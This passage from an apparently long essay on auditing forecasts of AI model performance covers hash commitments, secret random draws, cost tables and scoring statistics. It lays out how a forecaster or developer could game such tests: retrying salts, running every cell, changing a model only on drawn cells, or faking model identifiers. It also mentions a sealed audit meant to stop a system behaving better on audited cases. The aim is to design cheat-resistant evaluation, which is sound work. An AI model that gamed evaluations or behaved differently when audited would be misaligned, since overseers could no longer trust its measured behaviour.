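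Deriving the seed from the hash of the forecast table is hardly better, because the forecaster can change one salt, look at the new draw and try again. Suppose it has run 988 of the 9,880 cells and the draw takes 100. A draw made without retries would include about 10 cells it had already run. By trying a million salts, which a laptop can do in minutes, the forecaster would typically find a draw that included 26 or more. NoCherry also uses the hash of the commitment in its seed, but mixes it with a beacon value that doesn't exist yet when the keeper commits.

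### Studies that hashed their predictions in 2026

Several recent AI studies have committed to their predictions or analysis plans by hashing them, though without a secret draw. Proving the date of a hash seems harder than making one. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) prints the hash of the plan for its third study, but only a private repository records when the researchers froze the plan. A reader who obtains a copy can check that it matches the hash, but not that the researchers wrote it before the experiment. The predictions in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) have the same weakness, since their hashes and dates are in local records.

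Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, committed 83 testable clauses about how language models perform as judges of other models' output. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the bar they had set. They acknowledge that readers can't verify any of this without a timestamp from a third party. The low success rate is some reason to believe them, since people who backdated their predictions would presumably have done better. They also disclose that they committed one prediction at 01:43 on 29 August, after seeing results for two of the conditions it concerned, and that the run for the remaining condition finished at 02:00. Because the gap is only 17 minutes, it matters a great deal whose clock recorded the times.

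*Shot noise can decide capacity comparisons of quantum models* (2026) used an outside timestamp, but added it only later, by anchoring the hashes of all its plans in Bitcoin, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. The timestamp shows that the plans haven't changed since then, but the claim that they came before the experiments rests on the project's own change history. Liu and Tan have stronger evidence because they registered their plan with the Open Science Framework, an outside registry that dates each entry and keeps the old version when someone revises it.

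Some researchers have tried to enforce the commitment with software. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, wrote each plan's hash into its header and set up an automatic check that rejects any edit that leaves the plan and hash mismatched. A correction has to appear as a new version with its own hash. Lu (2026), in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, designed a program to block publication if no earlier registration existed, but later found no evidence that it had ever been switched on. Lu concludes that the dated file is "a record, not a gate". An administrator should test any such software before relying on it. Colorado's counties, for example, may practise the audit on test files from 20 days before an election.

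### When something goes wrong

**Drawn cells that fail to run.** Liu and Tan planned for crashes in advance. If a run stopped because of an equipment problem, such as running out of memory, a program repeated it with the same seed up to twice. If the training itself failed, the program used the next of 12 backup seeds. The operator saw no results during this process. An administrator can also fix replacements in advance by using the seed to put all the cells in a random order, so that cells 101, 102 and so on are the reserves for a draw of 100.

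The rules also have to separate failures of the equipment from failures of the model. Suppose the forecaster gives every cell a 90 percent chance of a pass. Ten of the 100 drawn cells run into the time limit, and the model passes 81 of the other 90. If the administrator leaves out the ten, the average Brier score is 0.09. If it counts them as failures, the score is 0.162. It seems right to count them as failures, because a user whose request runs into the time limit gets no answer either. A broken network connection, however, is a reason to run the cell again. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) offers a precedent for cells that nobody can grade. It marked some of its predictions "unscoreable" and never changed them to a pass or a failure afterwards.

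Cost can also cut a test short. Kumar and colleagues stopped one test after 30 of 400 items because it was costing too much. Another run stopped when their credit ran out, with 194 of 300 responses not fully judged, and they restarted it from the beginning. In a forecasting test it would be safer to keep the finished cells and run only the rest, because rerunning finished cells could change their results if the model varies from run to run.

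The forecaster might also refuse to open a forecast that has turned out badly. NoCherry counts an unopened item as failed, and the equivalent here is to give an unopened forecast a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

**Repeated submissions.** A forecaster could register several tables, wait for the draws and show only the one that did best. Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much this helps the keeper of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, when the auditor inspects 10 percent. The keeper escapes detection 35 percent of the time with one commitment, and 88 percent of the time with five hidden commitments and a free choice among the draws. Similarly, if sampling gives a forecaster's average Brier score a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score from five independent draws will be about 0.023 better than the forecasts' expected score.

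NoCherry's remedy is to agree on a name for the audit beforehand. An honest server accepts only one commitment under each name, and after the draw the auditor checks which commitments the servers have registered. This also catches a keeper who sees an unfavourable draw, abandons it and blames a server that didn't respond. The remedy doesn't stop someone from returning under a new identity, so the administrator has to know who it is dealing with. A regulator that tests one developer's model can accept only one table per model version and treat a withdrawal as a failure.

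A second attempt is more defensible when it is disclosed. Liu and Tan disclose that their method narrowly failed a test with nine seeds, and that they then modified the method and registered a new test with 18 seeds, which the modified method passed. When they later ran the original method on the same 18 seeds, it improved on the baseline by an average of 1.137 percentage points, compared with 0.916 for the modified one, so the first failure may have been partly bad luck. A forecaster who tries again has seen the results of the first draw, so the administrator should leave those cells out of the second draw and publish both scores.

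A developer that is also the forecaster can make its forecasts come true by changing the model after committing them. Once it knows which 100 cells were drawn, it only has to change the model's answers on those. Couteau and colleagues assume that nobody modifies the model during the audit. Zhang used a program that checked the model identifier returned with every answer and stopped if it differed from the expected one. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) recorded the server's fingerprint, a code for the system that produced the answers, for each scoring session. These checks catch a routine update by an outside provider, but a developer that wanted to cheat could keep sending the old identifier.

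It is safer for the developer to commit a hash of the model's weights in step 1 and for the administrator to run a copy that matches the hash. If the weights can't leave the developer's servers, the administrator can at least hide the draw until it has the answers. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a similar "sealed audit", in which the auditor picks a random subset of a system's future cases, publishes a salted commitment to its choice, and reveals it only after the outcomes are known. Until then, nothing distinguishes the audited cases from the others, so the system can't behave better on them.

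If the administrator makes such a sealed draw before the forecasts arrive, forecasters have to trust it not to leak the list. (The organisers of the choice prediction competitions, which test forecasts of how people choose between gambles, even ran their test problems before the deadline, but left the results unopened.) The administrator can avoid the need for this trust by committing a secret number in advance and combining it with a beacon value that appears after the forecaster has committed. Nobody can know the draw before the forecasts are fixed, and afterwards only the administrator can work it out. The administrator can then send the drawn cells to the developer's servers among many undrawn ones, and reveal the secret number after grading the answers.

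## What it costs to run the whole space instead of predicting it

A forecaster can still get around the secret draw by running thousands of cells, or all of them, before it commits. The size of the space and the cost of each run determine whether this is too expensive to be worthwhile.

### How many cells a cheat has to run

Suppose a forecaster picks a fraction f of the cells at random, runs them and enters what it saw. For the other cells it uses an additive baseline, which is a forecast built only from how the model does on each ingredient. Let L₁ be its expected Brier score on an executed cell and L₀ its expected score on the rest. Its expected score in the draw is then

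f × L₁ + (1 − f) × L₀

Setting this equal to the pass mark L∗ and solving for f gives

f = (L₀ − L∗) / (L₀ − L₁)

With L₀ = 0.20, L₁ = 0.05 and L∗ = 0.14, f is 0.06/0.15 = 0.4, so the forecaster has to run 3,952 of the 9,880 three-skill cells. L₁ is above zero because results vary from run to run. A forecaster that enters the result of a single run as a certainty scores 1 whenever the administrator's run comes out differently, so an L₁ of 0.05 means two runs disagree in one cell in twenty.

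If the forecaster knows which 200 cells will be drawn, it can cover them all with 200 runs, and 80 would be enough to reach the pass mark. Keeping the draw secret therefore multiplies the runs needed to cheat by about 49, which is the size of the space divided by the size of the draw. The 3,952 runs needed when the draw is secret don't depend on its size, so the administrator can draw more cells for a more precise score without reducing the number of runs needed to cheat.

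The formula gives an expected score, so a forecaster that runs exactly 40 percent of the cells would miss the pass mark in about half of all draws, and it would have to run more to pass reliably. But it can get by with fewer runs if it picks the cells where the baseline does worst. Suppose the baseline's expected score is 0.25 on half the cells, where it can do no better than a coin toss, and 0.15 on the other half. Running a coin-toss cell then lowers the expected score on that cell by 0.20, compared with an average of 0.15 for cells picked at random, and 2,964 runs are enough. Interpolation, fitting a statistical model to the executed cells to predict the others, can require even fewer. A stricter pass mark requires more runs (80 percent of the cells at a mark of 0.08), but it also fails honest forecasters who understand the model fairly well.

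### What a run costs

At one cent a cell, running the whole space costs $99, so keeping the test combinations secret would not stop a forecaster from running them all. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so one cent pays for a 200-token prompt and a 160-token answer. That is enough for a three-skill text in Skill-Mix, which has at most two sentences, if the model does not reason at length first. Even if grading and extra attempts made each cell ten times as expensive, the whole space would cost less than $1,000.

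Agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, cost more to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 agent runs on coding, web, science and customer service tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that one attempt at all 75 costs roughly $5,500, or $73 each.

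FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, is an expensive example. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives each attempt a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra's run over the 68 problems cost roughly $20,000, close to the maximum, because it ran out of budget on all but two of them.

| Price of one run | All 9,880 cells | 3,952 cells | 200 cells |
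|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 (short text) | $99 | $40 | $2 |
| $1.84 (average agent run) | $18,200 | $7,300 | $370 |
| $73 (MLE-Bench competition) | $720,000 | $290,000 | $15,000 |
| $300 (Erdős problem) | $3.0 million | $1.2 million | $60,000 |

The last column also shows what the administrator pays to run the drawn cells. Only the price from the Erdős problems applies here, because a forecaster who gave each problem a 3 percent chance would have scored about 0.03 on Astra's results without running anything.

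Three million dollars is more than most outside research groups could spend on a forecast. But a developer whose release depends on the score might well think it worth paying. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million, so running the whole space would add 3 to 6 percent. The developer would probably pay less than the table suggests, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts spending at standard customer prices, while a developer runs its model on its own hardware or at negotiated rates.

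Time may be the harder limit for tasks this long. At 72 hours a cell, running the whole space takes about 711,000 hours of working time. If the administrator allows one week between publishing the cells and taking the forecasts, the forecaster has to run about 4,200 attempts at once to cover the whole space, or 1,700 to cover 40 percent of it.

Prices also fall. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent on 30 July 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. A price cut doesn't invalidate forecasts that are already committed, but an administrator who reuses a space for the next model should recalculate the cost.

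The administrator can also make the space larger. Running all 7.9 billion five-skill tests in Skill-Mix would cost $79 million at one cent each. But an honest forecaster would then need a program to write the forecasts, because 7.9 billion are too many to fill in by hand.

### Committing a program instead of a table

A forecaster could cheat if allowed the seemingly simpler option of committing the program itself and running it only on the drawn cells. The program could contain a copy of the model, run that copy on the 200 drawn cells after the draw, and return the results as forecasts. A committed table prevents this because every entry has to exist before anyone knows the draw.

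The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, describes a related problem in *Competing with sampling*. ARC wants an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from an explanation of the network's structure. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs for the same length of time. If the explanation is only needed for one question, it can simply contain the answer, so ARC asks for an explanation that works for a randomly chosen question, much as the administrator draws cells after the commitment.

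That remedy would not keep out a copy of the model. ARC lets the explanation be about as large as the network, and its time limit allows as many runs of the network as the sampling the algorithm has to match. ARC excludes sampling by separately requiring the algorithm to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and an administrator needs a rule it can check.

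One rule caps the computing power that the program may use on each cell at well below what running the model on that cell would take. Chan's cap limits the forecaster's own computing, but this one applies only to the finished program, so the forecaster can study the model for as long as it likes beforehand.

ARC is running a contest that limits how much computation programs can use on a much simpler task. According to AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, contestants submit code that receives the weights of a small random network and estimates the average activation of its neurons. The code has no internet access and a fixed limit on arithmetic operations per network. If it exceeds the limit, the grader replaces its prediction with zeros. For the final ranking, the grader runs each team's chosen program on new networks generated from a private seed.

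The contest's compute cap is far too loose for a forecasting test. The second-phase budget is 2⁴¹ operations, enough for about 65,000 runs of a network that needs about 2²⁵ operations per run. The first-phase budget allowed about as many runs, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, which means running the network. The contest permits this, and no single run would give the average. In a forecasting test, a single run gives away most of the answer, so the cap has to be lower than the compute needed for one run.

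Someone also has to count the operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* warns that contestants could hack its counter, for instance by changing the counts stored in memory. The rules for the second phase ban compiled code, threads and any other way of computing that bypasses the counter, and a person reviews whatever the automatic checks can't settle.

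Capping a forecaster's compute below that of one run is fair only if good forecasts are possible within the cap. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, found that analysing a network's weights could estimate its expected output more accurately than running it on random inputs with the same compute. But the networks were wide and had random weights, and ARC says that the method breaks down as networks get deeper. Nobody has shown anything similar for a large language model. Cruder methods take almost no compute, though. An additive baseline, for example, looks up three numbers per cell and combines them.

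Alternatively, the forecaster can write any program, run it on every cell before the draw, and commit the table of results. A program that hides a copy of the model would then have to run it on thousands of cells, as in the formula above, and nobody has to trust a counter. This seems the better rule for a space of 9,880 cells. For 7.9 billion cells, even a program that needs only a millisecond per cell would take 91 days on one processor, or a little over two hours on 1,000, so a cap starts to look more attractive.

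### Forecasting a model that does not exist yet

Nobody can run a model before it exists, however cheap a run would be. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) uses this constraint to reduce p-hacking, which is trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. A researcher who has a language model label data can reword the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. Under the paper's protocol, the researcher uses current models to choose the prompt and the analysis, registers both along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

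They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and presumably none were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. Eleven set-ups varied the prompt and other settings, some to push the model towards the wrong answer. A set-up counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53 percent of the pairs.

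Across 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, 17 of 23 hacks in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task failed on the next model released. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. A researcher who registered on a random day in the period they studied would have waited a median of 10.3 days for a new model.

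The diary figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the 44 hacks may have been luck, which would not carry over to another model. A model choosing at random from each pair would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 in about 31 percent of attempts. Thomas and colleagues deliberately chose this low threshold to detect small shifts, and note that a standard significance test would have required 59 percent.

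The design transfers easily to outside forecasters. They commit their tables before the release, and the administrator draws and runs the cells afterwards. The rule for choosing the model must be precise enough for a third party to apply to any new release. It should also name a substitute in case the model can't do the task. Thomas and colleagues, for example, moved on to the next model if more than half of the answers were invalid.

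It works less well for the developer, which has the model long before the public does. A developer would have to commit its forecasts before training is far along, since a saved copy from late in training probably behaves much like the finished model. At that point the administrator can't test the model on each skill alone or find out how many skills to combine. The developer could also train on the published cells. Its score would partly depend on how well it predicted how training would turn out, which is a different skill from inferring how a finished model generalises.

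### Running a similar model instead

A forecaster can also run an earlier or smaller model on every cell and use the results to predict how the model under test will do. OpenAI charges a fifth as much per token for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-6 Astra, and a hundredth as much for GPT-6 Luna. If Sol and Luna used as many tokens as Astra, the $3 million space would cost about $590,000 to run on Sol and $30,000 on Luna. The forecaster might even use the model under test itself in a cheaper set-up. Hugging Face cites a comparison in which identical tasks cost up to 33 times as much depending on the agent's configuration. A small enough substitute model would also fit under the compute cap of a committed program.

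A stand-in that matches the model under test in 84 percent of the cells lets the forecaster meet the pass mark of 0.14 without running that model at all. If the two match in a share a of the cells, equally often for passes and failures, the forecaster reports a when the stand-in passes and 1 − a when it fails, and expects a score of a × (1 − a). This is 0.134 at 84 percent agreement and 0.16 at 80 percent. At 80 percent, the forecaster can put 0.16 in place of L₀ in the formula and needs to run the model under test on only about 1,800 cells, down from 3,952.

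The hacking study gives some evidence of how far one model's results carry over to the next, although most successive models in it came from different companies. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and set-up (24 percent) were hacks. A set-up that had hacked one model hacked the next in 27 percent of cases, so the earlier result hardly helped predict the later one. It helped more in the review task, where the overall rate was 12 percent and the rate after a hack was 26 percent. Within each company, at least half of the hacks failed on its next model, but there were few cases.

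A new model can also differ unexpectedly from earlier models by the same developer. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 judged the reviews in batches of ten, they wrongly called between 2 and 13 percent of them AI-written. A forecaster relying on those three models would have expected some of these mistakes from Opus 4.7, Anthropic's next model in the study, but it made none.

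But these were quirks, and real differences between cells may carry over better. When Thomas and colleagues built diary data in which the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the effect about as often as the same model on a fresh sample. Similarly, two models may well fail on the same combinations of skills because those combinations are hard.

An administrator can hardly forbid stand-ins, since a developer has already run its earlier models on many kinds of tasks. But the administrator can run the obvious candidates, such as the previous version and a smaller model from the same family, on the drawn cells. At Sol's prices, this would cost about $12,000 for 200 of the $300 cells. If the developer's forecasts are no better than forecasts based on the stand-in's results, its good score may reflect only that the two models are alike.

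## Scoring the forecasts from a sample of related cells

In the running example, the forecaster commits 9,880 forecasts and the administrator runs perhaps 200 cells. The score on those 200 is good evidence about the whole table only if the forecaster was just as honest about the other 9,680, and if an average over 200 cells is usually close to the average over all of them. Drawing the 200 cells at random meets both conditions. But cells that share a skill may pass or fail together, which affects what the administrator can conclude from the score and which forecasters it can tell apart.

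### Honesty about cells that nobody runs

A forecaster that believes a pass has probability p but reports f expects a Brier score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. If cell i has a probability πᵢ of entering the draw, the expected total over the drawn cells is the sum, over all N cells in the space, of

πᵢ × [(fᵢ − pᵢ)² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

Each forecast appears in only one term, so if every πᵢ is above zero and none depends on the forecasts, the forecaster minimizes the sum by setting every fᵢ to pᵢ. The score is therefore proper for the whole table, even though most cells are never scored.

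In a simple random draw of n cells from N, each cell's chance of being drawn, πᵢ, is n/N, and the expected value of the average score over the drawn cells equals the average over the whole space. If some cells have a higher chance than others, the administrator can divide each drawn cell's score by its πᵢ, add up the results and divide by N. Without these weights, forecasters would still do best by reporting what they believe, but the average would give too much weight to the cells with higher chances.

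When the choice of cells depends on the forecasts, forecasters can earn more by misreporting what they believe. This problem arises in decision markets, where experts forecast what would follow from each of several actions, someone then picks one action, and nobody observes the results of the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market's current forecasts are two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind, and the market pays experts for improving them. One expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports this, the company invests in wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only the solar forecast, which is never tested. If the expert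 also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the expert collects a reward.

An administrator who used the forecasts to choose cells would create a similar temptation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example that applies directly here. Suppose the model has a 50 percent chance of passing one cell and a 25 percent chance of passing another, and the administrator runs the cell with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the administrator runs the first cell, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. By claiming 20 percent for the first cell, the forecaster can make the administrator run the second and improve its expected score to about 0.19.

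The remedy in Chen, Kash and colleagues, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, is to pick the action at random and divide the score by the probability of picking it. They prove that this makes honest forecasts optimal for every action, and that it can only work if every action has some chance of selection. If two experts disagree only about an action that the company will never choose, any given report earns both the same expected score, so no scoring rule can give each a strict reason to report what they believe. Likewise, if the administrator announced that it would skip every cell with metaphor, the forecaster could enter anything in those 741 cells without affecting its score.

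With these weights, each cell's chance of selection may even depend on the forecasts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) show in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that the probability of selection and the weight cancel out, so an expert expects the same payoff as from a separate market on every action. The experts don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that none of them is zero. An administrator could therefore open the forecasts before the draw and give a higher chance of selection to cells where the developer expects its safeguards to fail. It would have to divide by the fixed number N rather than by the sum of the weights, because that sum would depend on the forecasts.

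Very small selection chances make the average score erratic. In a simple draw of 200, each drawn cell contributes one two-hundredth of the average. If a cell with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection were drawn, its weight would be about twenty times as large, and a Brier score of 1 on it would add 0.10 to the average. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, give this variance as a reason to look for alternatives to random choice. An administrator needs these alternatives less, because an unpromising cell uses up only one run, whereas a company that picks an unpromising investment is committed to it.

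A proper score does not protect against a forecaster who cares about something other than the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who uses a weather forecast to decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier's remedy is to add a payment that offsets what the expert gains or loses from the decision, but the mayor must know how much that is. A regulator could hardly offset what a release is worth to a developer. If a high forecast of dangerous behaviour counted against release, the developer might well submit low forecasts and accept a worse score. The regulator can at least avoid basing its decision on the forecasts.

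### How precise an average over 200 cells is

The standard error of the average is

(s/√n) × √(1 − n/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores from cell to cell. The second factor is the finite-population correction, a standard tool of survey statistics for draws without replacement from a finite list. It falls to zero when the administrator runs the whole space, since nothing is then left to chance. With s = 0.2, n = 200 and N = 9,880, the standard error is 0.0141 × 0.990, or about 0.014. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 in the draw would probably score between 0.13 and 0.19 on the whole space. Halving the error takes about 750 cells.

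The correction hardly matters here, but it would in a small space. If the administrator drew 30 of the 45 possible pairs of ten skills, the correction would reduce the standard error from 0.037 to 0.021.

The value of s depends on the forecasts as well as the model. A forecaster who enters 0.5 everywhere scores exactly 0.25 on every cell, so s is zero. If a forecaster enters 0.8 everywhere and the model passes 80 percent of cells, the forecaster scores 0.04 on the cells it passes and 0.64 on the rest, so s is 0.24.

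Some of this spread comes from the model's variation between runs, which the administrator can reduce by running each cell several times and averaging the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example for ordinary pass rates, with questions whose chances of a pass are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running every question a second time reduces the variance of the average by a third, and further repeats can never bring the total reduction above two-thirds. Using those second runs on new questions instead would halve the variance. An administrator with money for 400 runs should therefore normally run 400 cells once each. Miller also advises against reducing the variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. In a forecasting test, this would also change the behaviour that the forecaster had to predict.

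The usual 95 percent interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many scores are roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred datapoints, so a draw of 200 is borderline. The problem is worse when forecasts are confident. If a forecaster enters 99 percent for every cell and the true pass rate is 99 percent, the model passes all 200 cells in about 13 percent of draws. Every score in such a draw is 0.0001, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the forecaster's expected score is 0.0099.

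A comparison between two forecasters can be more precise than either forecaster's score. If both predict the same drawn cells, Miller recommends subtracting their scores cell by cell and computing the standard error from those differences. If two average scores each have a standard error of 0.014, their difference has a standard error of 0.020 when they come from separate draws, but 0.009 when they come from the same draw and the forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.8. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, most published evaluations of language models still have no error bars.

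### When cells pass and fail together

The sample average is an unbiased estimate of the average over this space, however strongly the outcomes are correlated, because the randomness lies in the draw. If the administrator ran all 9,880 cells and wrote each score on a slip of paper, some slips might carry similar numbers because their cells share a skill. An average over 200 slips picked at random would still have the right expected value, and its standard error would depend only on how much the numbers on the slips vary.

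The administrator picks cells one at a time, so correlation between related cells does not make the standard error too small unless the administrator wants to draw conclusions about skills that are not on its list. Correlation matters a great deal in reading-comprehension tests such as DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. DROP's makers picked passages and included all the questions about each one. Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points for a model's score on DROP when treating the questions as independent, and 1.34 when allowing for correlation within passages.

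A regulator probably cares less about these 40 skills than about whether the developer can forecast combinations of skills in general. For this purpose the 40 skills are the sample, and the 200 cells are not 200 separate pieces of evidence, because many of them share skills. Suppose each skill makes the forecaster's scores a little better or worse on every cell that includes it, and these effects account for 30 percent of the variance in scores, 10 percent for each of a cell's three skills. The standard error for skills in general is then about 0.033, more than twice the earlier figure. Drawing more cells hardly helps, because even a run of the whole space would still involve only 40 skills and leave a standard error of 0.03.

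The administrator can estimate this larger error from the draw by clustering, which means allowing for the correlation between cells that have something in common. In Miller's version every question belongs to one cluster, whereas a cell belongs to three, one for each skill. A natural extension is

SE² = (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where sᵢ is the score on cell i, s̄ is the average, and the sum covers each cell paired with itself and, in both orders, every two drawn cells with at least one skill in common. About 21 percent of all pairs of cells share a skill, which comes to some 4,200 of the 19,900 pairs in a draw of 200. If scores on such cells tend to be high or low together, the added terms are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With only 40 skills the estimate is rough, and it can even come out negative. It also treats the skills as a random sample of some larger set, although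 in practice somebody picks them.

Correlation also makes it harder to tell a forecaster who understands the model from one who guessed well. Suppose the model can handle red herrings on their own, but nobody knows whether it still can when they are combined with two other skills. It is equally likely to succeed in all 741 of these cells or fail in all of them. A draw of 200 will include about 15 of them. If the model succeeds, a forecaster who guessed 90 percent for all 741 cells will improve their average score by 0.018 compared with entering 50 percent, which is more than one standard error. The 15 good forecasts all come from one lucky guess, and a larger draw would not reveal this because the guess was right for all 741 cells.

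The same correlation allows a forecaster to gamble on a pass mark. Suppose it needs an average Brier score of 0.14 or lower to pass, and it averages 0.135 on the 185 cells other than the 15 red-herring cells. If it honestly enters 50 percent for those 15, its overall average is 0.144 and it fails. If it enters 100 percent, it gets 0.125 or 0.200, depending on the model, and passes half the time. The Brier score is proper, so honest forecasts give the best expected score, but this forecaster is only trying to pass. If the outcomes in the 15 cells were independent, the gamble would almost always fail.

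### Forecasting cells jointly

The average Brier score does not reward a forecaster for knowing that all 741 cells will have the same outcome. That forecaster enters 50 percent in each cell, as does one who has no idea how the cells are related, and both score 0.25. But the knowledge matters for decisions. The better-informed forecaster would put the chance that the model fails in more than 500 cells at 50 percent, while someone who treated the cells as independent would put it at practically zero.

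To reward this knowledge, the administrator can ask for a joint forecast, which assigns a probability to each pattern of outcomes across several cells. The joint log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the pattern that occurred. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. Independent forecasts of 50 percent for the 15 drawn cells give every pattern a probability of 1 in 2¹⁵, so they score 15 × ln 2 ≈ 10.4 nats. The correct joint forecast gives "all pass" and "all fail" a probability of one-half each, so it scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

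*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) defines this score for machine-learning systems and shows why single forecasts can be a poor basis for choosing a combination. In one example, a service recommends two films to a customer of unknown taste, hoping the customer will enjoy at least one. Two of the films each have a 62 percent chance of pleasing the customer, and two others each have a 50 percent chance. The second pair is the better choice because each type of customer is almost certain to like one of those films. With the first pair, the chance that the customer likes neither is over 10 percent. A developer choosing a main tool and a backup for an agent has the same problem. The developer should pick tools that don't fail on the same tasks, but can't identify them from forecasts for each tool alone.

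Nobody can list probabilities for all 2²⁰⁰ patterns that 200 pass/fail cells can produce. A forecaster can instead commit a set of scenarios, each with a weight and a full forecast table. For example, the model might cope with red herrings in combination in one scenario but not in another. Cells are independent within a scenario, so the probability of a pattern is the product of the cells' probabilities. The forecaster's overall probability is the weighted average of these products across scenarios, which the administrator can calculate for whichever cells it draws. With 50 scenarios, each entry in the forecast table becomes a list of 50 numbers, and the hash commitment works as before.

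A joint forecast is equivalent to a series of single forecasts in which the forecaster learns each outcome before predicting the next. For example, a forecaster might consider two scenarios equally likely, one in which the model passes each red-herring cell with probability 0.9 and one in which it passes each with probability 0.1. The forecast for the first cell is 0.5. If the model passes, the first scenario's probability rises to 0.9, and the forecast for the second cell is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a second pass, the forecast for the third is 0.89. The product of the three forecasts is 0.365, which is also the joint forecast's probability of three passes, (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so both methods have the same total log loss of 1.01 nats, regardless of the order of the cells. Three independent forecasts of 0.5 would have a total log loss of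 2.08 nats.

The administrator could therefore drop the scenarios, reveal results one at a time and let the forecaster revise. But the administrator has to name each cell before asking for the forecast, and a forecaster with access to the model could then run it on that cell. A forecaster that commits to a joint forecast fixes all its revisions in advance. Wen and colleagues also prove that a forecaster needs joint knowledge to update well. If it keeps only a running summary of past results, it can predict the next outcomes nearly as well as possible only if the summary keeps nearly all the information in those results about the later outcomes taken together.

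Under the log score, a forecaster who allowed only "all pass" and "all fail" suffers an infinite loss if 14 of the 15 cells pass and one fails, because it gave that pattern a probability of zero. With the two softer scenarios in the last example, it would lose only 4.5 nats. To guard against this, a forecaster can give 1 percent of the weight to a scenario in which each cell passes independently with its ordinary forecast probability. It then never loses more than ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats compared with committing only those ordinary forecasts.

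*Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) argues that joint forecasts are unnecessary if the aim is a low expected loss, because a separate forecast for each test point is enough. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) in effect rejects that aim by proving that forecasts with the best possible single-point log score can still lead to decisions no better than random ones. Wen and colleagues mention a paper by Wang and others, which found that joint log scores added little in practice to what the single-point scores already showed.

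The disagreement about practice may result from which points the researchers draw. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, point out that randomly drawn inputs are often so weakly related that a forecaster gains nothing in a joint score by modeling how their outcomes depend on one another. In one experiment they compared an ideal forecaster with one that always answered 50 percent. With five or more input dimensions, the two forecasters' joint scores differed by less than a factor of two, even over 10,000 random inputs. Ten inputs were enough for a twofold difference when the researchers drew them, with repeats, from two random points. On real datasets, the methods they compared were about equally good at single predictions after tuning, but the quality of their joint predictions differed significantly.

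The running example lies between these extremes. A simple draw includes about 15 cells for each skill, enough for a joint score to reward knowledge about single skills. But it averages only 0.77 cells for each pair of skills, and a given pair has an 18 percent chance of appearing in two or more cells. So a forecaster who knows that metaphor and modus ponens interfere with each other, whatever the third skill is, would get little credit for expecting those cells to fail together.

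### Other scores for groups of cells

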